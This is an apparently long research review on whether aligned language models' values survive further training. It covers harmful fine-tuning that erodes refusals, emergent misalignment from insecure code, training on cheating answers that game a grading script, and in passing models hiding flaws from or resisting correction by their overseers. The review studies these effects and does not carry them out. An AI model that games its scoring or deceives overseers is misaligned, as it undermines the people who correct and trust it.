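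Ly and Gong's own test with a pretrained model suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then used the resulting model as the reference point for pairs of nearly identical starting models. After training at a nearly optimal learning rate, the two models in a pair disagreed on 27% of reviews on average. Reducing the initial difference between them by ten orders of magnitude had no measurable effect on disagreement (the functional exponent was −0.001 ± 0.004). At a learning rate 500 times smaller, disagreement was only 0.1%, but this may be simply because neither model had changed much.

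The 27% figure probably includes some failed runs. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so 27% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 13.5%. BERT's error rate on film reviews is usually lower. If nearly identical starting points produced some models that learned the task and others that didn't, the difference in behaviour would be serious, but an ordinary accuracy test would catch it.

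The two BERT results might differ because of the learning rates or because the studies measured different things. Two models can have no loss barrier between them and still disagree on individual examples. Ly and Gong's result still shows that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee reproducible fine-tuning. Neither study measured anything like honesty or willingness to accept correction.

### Safety scores across random seeds

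A few studies have measured how much safety varies when researchers repeat a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, a number that controls choices such as the order of the training data. Changing the seed is a much larger change than flipping one bit, but in Ly and Gong's classifiers the two produced a similar spread in accuracy. If values behaved the same way, the variation between seeds would be a reasonable estimate of how often near-identical models end up with different values.

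Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They gave every model 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the models fulfilled in every case. In the most extreme example, a model fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests after four passes through the data, depending on the seed.

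Some of that range is probably measurement noise. If every answer from the five models independently had the same chance of being safe, their scores would still typically spread over about five percentage points. The seed seems to have affected how much safety the models lost, but not whether they lost it. This fits a smooth drift away from safe behaviour better than a riddled basin, in which some runs should have stayed safe.

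Emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, looks less consistent at first. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one. The table shows how many points each of these five models lost on a ten-point alignment scale, relative to its secure-code counterpart.

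| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The three inconsistent models didn't clearly reach opposite outcomes. With the first seed, Llama's loss of 0.99 just missed the threshold for significance, while Qwen3-235B's loss of 1.02 passed it. All five models did worse with the second seed. If the seed affected each model independently, all five would change in the same direction only one time in sixteen, so the second runs may have shared something, such as the order of the examples.

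The seed could also change when misalignment appears. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. Two runs that would reach the same outcome can therefore look different if researchers stop them at the same step. In a riddled basin, the difference between runs would remain however long training continued.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched more directly for alternative outcomes by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They hoped to reach a solution that fitted the training data equally well but left the model better aligned, and found no strong examples. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If tiny differences in the starting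 weights determined those answers, such predictions should fail, unless the differences affected only a small part of the model's behaviour.

These studies are too small to rule out rare failures. If one run in ten produced a badly misaligned model, a study with two seeds would miss it 81% of the time, and a study with five would miss it 59% of the time. Larger surveys often don't repeat their runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset but uses one seed for each, because more would have taken too much computing time, so its error bars leave out most of the variation between training runs.

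## The shape of the safe region around an aligned model's weights

The experiments with random seeds compared models after fine-tuning had changed them. Other researchers have measured how far they can shift an aligned model's weights in a chosen direction, without further fine-tuning, before it starts to help with harmful requests. These measurements map the safe region, which is different from the basin of attraction.

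### Random pushes

In 2024 Peng and colleagues altered the weights of chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction and rescaled it layer by layer, so that a push of size α = 0.1 changed every layer by a tenth of that layer's overall size. Without this rescaling, a push that barely affected a layer with large weights could ruin one with small weights. They gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and recorded S(α), the percentage it failed to refuse. S stayed low near the original weights, then jumped as α grew.

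To compare models, they averaged the safety margin over many pushes:

V = average of [100 − S(α)], for α from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < 100.

Before any push to their weights, all four models fulfilled at most 2.5% of a larger set of 520 harmful requests. Their margins differed more, at about 90 for Llama 3, 85 for Llama 2 and 82 for Mistral. Peng and colleagues give both 73 and 77 for Vicuna.

V is meant to forecast how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. After training on the same small set of harmful examples, Llama 2 fulfilled 85% of harmful requests and Vicuna, which has a lower margin, fulfilled 89%. This order matches the forecast, but with only two models, chance alone would produce a match half the time.

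Taken literally, the formula also doesn't measure the width of the safe region. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond that, while another does the same with a cutoff of α = 0.4. Both models score 100, because the condition S(α) < 100 excludes every point at which a model is completely unsafe. If the average included those points, the scores would be 20 and 80.

A developer can change the margin around a model's weights by editing only the system prompt. An early version of Mistral scored 74 with its default system prompt, 21 with none and 86 with the one written for Llama 2, although the weights at the centre of the scan were the same each time.

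### Flat directions and cliffs

Huanran Chen and colleagues tested more than random directions in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. For the random scans, they added noise to every weight and measured its scale by the typical change to a single weight. The coding score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a scale of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

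Chen and colleagues couldn't test every direction, so they estimated what share is flat. They sampled random directions, counted how often the safety score didn't change at all, and calculated the lowest true share compatible with that count. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions were flat at a scale of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. These scales are hard to reconcile with the coding scores, which had already reached zero at 0.006, or with the safety score in the same scan, which they describe as constant only up to 0.001. The percentages may well be right for some amount of noise, but it isn't clear how much.

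They also searched for the worst direction by repeatedly adjusting a fixed-size change to the weights to do as much damage as possible. Every score had already reached its worst value at the smallest step they plotted. The scan therefore shows a cliff very close to the model's original weights, but not exactly how close.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The line from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random direction. The line produced by training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, had a narrower safe stretch with steeper sides. Along the line produced by harmful training, refusals collapsed quickly while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern for insecure code, the kind of data that can cause emergent misalignment. The model left the safe region sooner in the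 insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, but its general knowledge held up equally well in both.

### What a radius of 251 means

Chen and colleagues also measured how far various changes moved the weights, defining distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights.

| Starting from the aligned Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Limit of the region with a proven guarantee | about 0.01 |
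| Brief harmful fine-tuning | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| The base model, before alignment | 26 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Radius of the flat region in random directions | 251 |

They conclude that common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the flat region. But the base model is also inside that region, at about a tenth of the 251 radius from the aligned model, and it is less safe. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) scored the base model's answers to harmful requests at 1.90 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.30 for the aligned version.

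This is possible because a random push spreads its length over about 7 billion dimensions, one for each weight. The radius of 251 comes from adding noise at a scale of 0.003 to each weight, since 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251. Such a push typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The harmful fine-tuning run moved it 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times as far. So the random scan barely tests the direction of harmful fine-tuning, even though its pushes are thousands of times longer. Earlier researchers had found that plots along random directions fail to capture training paths, so Peng and colleagues made their plots along the straight line between the first and last models instead.

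Most of each curve in Chen and colleagues' plots describes models that no training run produced. A point at a scale of 0.001 is about 84 units from the start, more than a thousand times as far as the harmful run moved the weights. The plots also follow straight lines, while real training paths bend.

The guarantee in the first row of the table covers every direction, including the worst. Let p be the model's average safety score when noise of scale σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance d, the average score under the same noise is at least

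Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 61% at d = 0.003 and 2% at d = 0.01. At 0.071 it is practically zero. Doubling σ while keeping p the same would raise the guarantee at d = 0.01 to 35%. The formula is correct for any direction, but even the gentlest fine-tuning run in the table is far outside the distance at which it promises anything useful.

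### Does a wider region protect against fine-tuning?

Larger models have wider flat regions. Peng and colleagues found this in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Chen and colleagues found it across six sizes of Qwen2.5, where the 32-billion-weight model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. They infer that larger models should also resist fine-tuning better.

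In Schreiber and Goldstein's emergent misalignment experiments, the five models that became significantly more misaligned all had at least 30 billion weights. This gives some reason to doubt that size alone protects a model from misalignment.

Chen and colleagues tested the link between noise and fine-tuning more directly on small language models with 127 million weights. They trained several versions by different methods, then measured the error on web text after adding random noise and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The table gives the error at the largest noise and the largest fine-tuning distance they tested.

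| Training method | Original error | After noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 7.41 |
| Noise in the weights | 3.11 | 3.52 | 4.95 |
| Weak noise in the activations | 3.06 | 4.97 | 12.94 |
| Strong noise in the activations | 3.23 | 3.72 | 9.79 |

They report a strict correspondence between resisting noise and resisting fine-tuning. The second row supports this and is good evidence that developers can widen the region deliberately. The last two rows contradict it, because both models withstood random noise better than the ordinary one but did worse after fine-tuning. The version with weak noise in its activations (the signals passed between layers) also did worst of all on the three other fine-tuning datasets. A wide region in random directions may help, but it doesn't reliably predict what training will do, and none of these tests measured safety.

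### Long and short axes

If only a few directions are dangerous, developers could try to identify them and steer training away from them. In *AsFT*, Shuo Yang and colleagues computed an alignment direction by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's, and a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data. They then measured how far a model could move along each before it became unsafe.

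| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The safe region is therefore much longer in one direction than in the other. The harmful direction was also almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the danger to safety comes from movement at right angles. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a space with billions of dimensions nearly every direction is close to a right angle with the alignment direction, including the random ones that Peng and Chen found to be mostly harmless. The danger must come from particular directions among these.

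Their defence still worked well. They added a penalty to the training loss,

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²,

where ΔW⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the deviation and pulls the weights back, so it acts as a restoring force for as long as developers keep it in place. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on maths problems mixed with some harmful examples. Ordinary training left a model that gave harmful answers to 56% of malicious requests, while training with the penalty reduced this to 14.4% and slightly improved maths accuracy, from 23.8% to 26%. When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, harmful answers stayed common.

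Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that the alignment direction is specific to safety. In five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, they found the directions in which alignment had changed each layer's weights most. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on maths and on harmful data, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions encoded safety, this should have affected the harmful update differently from the maths one. Instead, both updates were more effective when restricted to these directions than when restricted to an equal number of random ones.

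In Llama 2, for example, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. The half of the directions chosen for their importance in alignment preserved 52% of that rise, while a random half preserved 25%. For maths, the important half preserved about 60% of the accuracy gain and the random half about 50%. The alignment directions amplified both kinds of learning, though in this model they seem to have amplified harmful learning more. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths and harmful data and removed the alignment directions from the result, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together.

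Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. The harmful update never overlapped most with the alignment update, although this would be expected if both acted on a shared safety mechanism. In the aligned models, it often overlapped more with the maths update. They conclude that no linear subspace (a flat slice of the weight space through the starting point) isolates safety from general learning. This doesn't rule out a curved or more complicated separation.

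Both groups tested Llama 2 on grade-school maths, so the choice of model or task probably doesn't explain why only one could reduce harm without losing accuracy. The timing of the intervention might explain it. Ponkshe and colleagues deleted parts of an update after training had finished, which removes whatever the model had learned in those parts. With a penalty during training, the model can still learn the same maths in a different way. If this is right, developers can constrain a model during training without knowing where its safety is stored, but they can't remove the harm afterwards without losing accuracy.

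### Restoring safety through curvature

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to restore models' safety after fine-tuning had weakened it. They fine-tuned three aligned models on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, which raised the share of harmful responses in Llama 3.1 from 1.4% to 25.5%. They then looked for a change to the weights that would make harmful answers less likely while barely affecting performance on ordinary tasks.

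Their method relies on curvature, which describes how quickly the error on a task grows as the weights move. The basic step is

Δθ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that most quickly makes the harmful answers less likely, and H is the curvature of the error on ordinary tasks. Suppose two directions are equally good at suppressing harmful answers, but the curvature is 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. The step then goes a hundred times further in the second, where ordinary performance hardly depends on the weights.

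| Model | Harmful responses before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |

The repair also increased Peng and colleagues' safety margin for Qwen from 21.1 to 56.1, so it made models with nearby weights safer, as well as the repaired model itself. But when an attacker supplied the first few words of Llama 3.1's answer, the repair undid only about half of the damage from fine-tuning. The model gave harmful responses to this attack 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.4% after it and 63% after the repair.

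Bach and colleagues think the repair is possible because fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to a less influential part of the weight space without erasing it. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning changed the pattern of the error's curvature around Llama 3's weights by only 1.46% for harmful text, compared with 20.37% for general text. In four of the six models they examined, the errors on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning also had a correlation above 0.99.

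These measures can miss a loss of safety. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer easier to produce by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect and the curvature identical, but the model would be more dangerous. A shift like this could explain how the pattern survived while harmful responses became common. The repair is better evidence that much of the safety training was recoverable, at least when developers supply examples of the harm they want to prevent. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had made the models less safe.

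### Sharp edges and pass/fail scores

Peng and colleagues thought the flat floor and sudden edge were specific to safety, because scores on algebra, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually as they altered the weights. Chen and colleagues found flat floors for maths, coding and general knowledge too. They attribute the disagreement to different scoring methods. Tests that mark each answer right or wrong produce flat regions with sharp edges, while measures based on the probability of the correct text produce a smooth slope.

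A pass/fail score could create an edge even if the model changes gradually. Suppose the probability that a model begins its answer with a refusal falls steadily from 99% with no push to 1% with a push of size 1. If the model always chooses the likelier opening, it refuses up to a push of 0.5 and complies after that. If most of the requests in a test switch from refusal to compliance at about the same distance, the total score will also look like a step.

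Chen and colleagues reply that this thresholding is only part of the explanation. They gave a harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and to noisy copies of it, and made each model always choose its most likely next word, so that only the noise could change the answer. The copies still refused, but in different words, and one added an offer to explain good security practice. The noise was therefore large enough to change individual words, but it didn't change the decision to refuse. Chen and colleagues call this semantic stability.

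This shows that the flat region contains models that behave differently, not just copies with identical outputs. But the evidence comes from a single request and doesn't show how close any of the copies came to complying. Tracking the probability of refusal along the same pushes would measure that.

A smooth decline in probability can produce a sudden drop in a safety score, so a sudden drop doesn't by itself show that the boundary is complicated. A flat score isn't evidence against riddling either. Peng and colleagues tested about 20 points along each axis, so they would probably have missed a narrow unsafe patch between two of them. None of these scans followed the altered models through later training, which is where riddling would show.

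### Refusal is a narrow proxy for values

Most of these safety scores measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Peng and colleagues usually checked this by searching for typical refusal phrases, which can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The base version of Llama 2 sometimes repeated its system prompt, and the search counted the repetition as a refusal. At the far ends of the scan, Llama 2 produced gibberish, which contained no refusal phrases and so counted as compliance. Scores from a separate safety classifier showed a similar shape, and Llama 2 wrote fluent harmful answers at moderate distances, so the edge isn't just an artefact of the phrase search.

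Refusal can also outlast other abilities. When Llama 2's weights were shifted by 0.25 in one direction, it still refused to help someone create computer viruses, but it could no longer add $8,000 and half of $8,000. With an equal shift in the opposite direction, it did the sum correctly and gave advice on the viruses. A model that is too confused to help anyone may therefore look safe on a refusal test.

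The region's shape also depends on the prompts used to test the model. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 with six prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat its safeguards. Four worked on the original model, but some versions with small random changes to their weights were significantly safer, because the prompts exploited features of the original's exact weights.

Values such as honesty towards developers or willingness to accept correction could have safe regions of different shapes. A model might refuse every request in these tests and still hide a flaw from the developers trying to fix it. To map those regions, researchers would need to give each altered model a chance to deceive its overseers or resist a change to its goals, and score what it did.

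## Whether further training returns a model to its values

If good values are an attractor, a model that has drifted slightly from them should return to them under further training. Most of the relevant research is about why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. Some of it suggests that models do return to something, though perhaps not to the values their developers gave them.

### How harmless training reaches sensitive weights

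Springer and colleagues describe in most detail how training on a harmless task could push a model away from alignment. They measure a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability that a model gives to the ideal responses. They start from a model θ* that matches those responses exactly. If its weights then change by Δθ, the loss of skill is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) records how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. The theory assumes that F is large in only a few directions. Along those, moving twice as far does four times the damage.

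Now suppose the model trains on an unrelated task, such as maths. Its weights follow the path

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g,

where t is the training time, g is the gradient of the maths loss at the start, and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The term −t g is a straight line. If it runs at right angles to the sensitive directions, it does no damage, and a developer who checked only the first update would see nothing wrong. The t² term bends the path. If it bends towards the sensitive directions, the displacement along them grows as t², and the damage, which depends on the square of the displacement, grows as t⁴. This is where the fourth power comes from. It also makes early damage easy to miss, because a tenth of the training does only one ten-thousandth of the damage.

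Springer and colleagues assume that the path bends this way. They call the strength of the bending γ and require it to exceed some positive value, but their experiments don't measure γ because calculating the curvature involved takes too much compute for large models. They also allow the initial gradient to overlap slightly with the sensitive directions, by an amount ε. The guaranteed displacement is then γt²/2 − εt, minus terms of order t³, so the theorem guarantees no displacement until t exceeds about 2ε/γ.

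The assumption that the model starts out perfectly aligned also matters, because such a model can only get worse. An update could make a slightly misaligned model better or worse, although Springer and colleagues say their results extend to weaker assumptions.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated F for each module of a model from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. This result is partly due to the method, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions they used. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives results for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

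| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The same kind of maths training badly damaged one model and barely affected the other. Datasets generally did more harm when the weight changes they caused overlapped more with the sensitive directions. The overlap didn't predict harm under LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With LoRA, Llama's score stayed at 1.10 after training on either the summaries or the maths problems, so fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always cause damage. The overlap score compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether damage grows as t⁴.

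Even if it does, the theorem applies only up to some time t₀, and very different endings can follow the same beginning. Suppose the displacement in a sensitive direction is

y(t) = h e^(−t) (1 − e^(−t))²,

where h is a small constant. Gradient descent on a suitable bowl-shaped loss with three weights follows almost exactly this path. At first y grows as t², so the damage grows as t⁴. It peaks at t ≈ 1.1, and by t = 5 it has fallen to 0.2% of the peak. Damage that began the same way could also level off or keep growing.

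### The pull of the pretrained model

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then align it with far less data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further training tends to pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. If they are right, the attractor is the pretrained model, and alignment is a deviation from it that further training tends to remove.

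Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. When new data arrive, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times faster. But the proof assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, and developers usually fine-tune a model on the new data alone.

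To test for a rebound, researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe examples were safer at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe behaviour whether or not there is a rebound, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of a rebound.

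If safety were a single number that behaved like a spring, the models also shouldn't have overtaken one another. Once two models had the same score, the same training would have changed both equally. Something the safety score leaves out must therefore have affected how quickly each model changed.

Other evidence for a pull towards pretraining comes from comparing training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples with either the largest gradients or typical ones. After training on the largest-gradient examples, Qwen 2.5 fulfilled 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after training on typical ones. Its outputs were also closer to the pretrained model's (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18) and further from the aligned model's (0.25, against 0.17). But even with the largest-gradient examples, Llama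 3.1 stayed much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Some harmless training therefore seems to move models only part of the way back towards their pretrained behaviour.

### What the rebound force depends on

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the training equations themselves. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer to some prompt. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores any overlap in wording between aligned and misaligned answers, one training step changes S in proportion to

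S(1 − S) [D − S c₊ + (1 − S) c₋].

D, the driving force, measures how much more the training data resemble the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. The other two terms in the brackets make up the rebound force. They depend on c₊ and c₋, which measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned answers are on a few wordings. A model that always refuses with the same sentence has a high c₊.

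The rebound terms cancel when S = c₋/(c₊ + c₋). If both kinds of answer are equally varied, S is 50% at this point. If the aligned answers are three times as concentrated as the others, S is 25%. The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, so this rebound isn't a return to the pretrained state. The rebound also can't change S by itself. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own answers, D exactly cancels the rebound and S doesn't change on average.

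Huang and colleagues trained three base models first on safe or misaligned answers, then on the opposite kind. Safe models quickly returned to their original level of safety, and misaligned models lost most of their misalignment within a few steps. The length of the first stage hardly affected the speed of these changes. The models therefore left the misaligned state as easily as the safe one, which is hard to reconcile with either state being a strong attractor.

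In a variant meant to isolate the rebound, the second stage used Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions not specifically about safety. At the same level of safety, models that had learned a fixed refusal template still lost it faster than those that had learned varied refusals, as the theory predicts. But Huang and colleagues had also used Alpaca to prepare the models before the experiment, so training on it again might have retaught them their original behaviour, even if they had no internal tendency to return to it.

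The advice to train on varied safe answers seems sound either way, because in these experiments variety made the models safer and slowed their later loss of safety.

### Moving the place a model returns to

If models do fall back towards pretraining, developers could try to make the pretrained model better behaved. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They added millions of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

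Without the extra documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced the rate from 45% to 31%. The documents about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks that Tice and colleagues had not used to write those documents.

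All the models then received the same alignment training. With a system prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The effect of pretraining therefore persisted. But the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AIs became better aligned than the ordinary one despite starting out worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply returned to what they learned in pretraining.

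In Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity, the pull depends on the size of each dataset, but the amount of text also mattered less than this suggests. One model was trained on good documents only at the very end of pretraining, and they made up about a thousandth of its pretraining text. After alignment training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as many such documents throughout pretraining. Recent training seems to count for more than its share of the data.

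Tice and colleagues also tested elasticity directly by training the finished models on 728 million tokens (word fragments) of Python code and multiple-choice questions. None of the models returned to its pretrained level of misalignment. The ordinary model is the most informative case because alignment training had changed its behaviour, so it could have reverted. This is good evidence that further training does not always revive pretrained behaviour, though the models were small, each condition had only one training run, and the test measured choices between two written options.

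Good documents improved the models' starting point, but they didn't protect the models from deliberately bad data or create a pull strong enough to bring them back. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, all four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

### Emergent misalignment as a test of attraction

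The broad misalignment in those models is an example of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and told users to electrocute themselves. Nothing in the code required this behavior, so if good values were a strong attractor, the model should have learned to write insecure code and otherwise behaved normally.

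That narrow outcome appears to be possible but hard to reach. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues make this case in their 2026 paper "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard". According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper found that the broad solution is much easier to achieve, judged by efficiency and stability.

A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice about finance is the sum of a general tendency, a, and a tendency specific to finance, b. Fitting the training data requires a + b = 1. If we measure the size of the change as a² + b², changing only b gives 1, while splitting the change equally gives 0.5. If training favours small changes to the weights, it will arrive at the equal split, and half of the bad behaviour will spread to every other subject. Good answers about other subjects would prevent this by forcing a towards zero,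 but narrow datasets don't contain any.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a better-aligned solution and didn't find one, which fits this picture. In some pairs of runs, the model that fit the data more closely was also better aligned, but the largest of these gaps in alignment shrank steadily as they asked the models more questions, as would happen if most of it were sampling noise. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it makes a nearby better-aligned solution less likely but doesn't rule one out.

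They also compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they were built from. If emergent misalignment were simply a rebound to pretraining, the two should do badly on the same questions. On the larger question sets, the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.3, so one model's scores explain roughly 9% of the variation in the other's. The pretrained model seems to influence what a misaligned model does, but the new training data matter too.

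Broad misalignment attracts a model while the model trains on bad advice, but Huang and colleagues' models left it after a few steps on benign data, so these results don't show that it is an attractor in general. At most, they suggest that a model tends to end up wherever its latest training data can most easily move it.

### Repeated misalignment and repair

A model that recovers quickly might still differ from the original. To test this, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, and also on good, then bad, then good. The dataset paired a safe and a risky answer to each of 6,000 questions. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the misaligned answers.

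At first the results looked like strong evidence that the model's aligned values were an attractor. After the model became misaligned, about 40 good examples were enough to realign it. More surprisingly, it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice, as if the first cycle had made it resistant.

Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they rewrote the good answers to similar lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They found similar patterns with medical advice. Much of the original effect had come from this difference in length, and a developer who relied on it would have overestimated how easily bad training can be reversed and how long the repair lasts.

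They also found no reliable internal sign of the change. Earlier research had reported that the direction of training turns sharply when a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a turn around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't coincide with the misalignment they measured. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse.

The immunity would have been a case of hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on its history as well as its present conditions. A magnet, for example, stays magnetised after the current that magnetised it stops. For AI values, hysteresis could mean that one round of good training permanently deepens the basin. The length-matched results give little support for such a lasting effect.

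Huang and colleagues found a weaker kind of hysteresis, which affects how fast a model changes. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the models' scores were near their original level, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior. This happened with safe answers, misaligned answers and the tone of film reviews. After developers repair a misaligned model, it may therefore behave normally but need only a few bad examples to become misaligned again.

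These models could also have retained only superficial features. The first and third stages used the same kind of data, so a model that retained only the data's length or style would relearn faster too. Repeating the experiment with good answers in a new style would help show whether anything like a value had persisted.

A model that returns to its old misalignment score may not have returned to its old values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and finds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can have very different mixes of these behaviours. A model back at its old score might have become less deceptive and more inclined to flatter. Two models with equal scores could then end differently under the same training, even if their basins had smooth boundaries, because they did not start close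 together.

### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Most of these experiments use data that are either good or bad. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where mixing the two did not produce an effect somewhere in between. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In the "poisoned" examples, the answers cheated the scoring, and a system prompt told the model that passing the grading script was its only goal. Developers sometimes use such prompts in the hope that the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent.

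When every training example was poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the cheating prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%, though it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. Each figure comes from the point in training when the model did worst under the cheating prompt, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat high, but every mixture was measured the same way.

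The effect was much larger for a harmless trait. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for as long on Michael's lists alone had no such effect.

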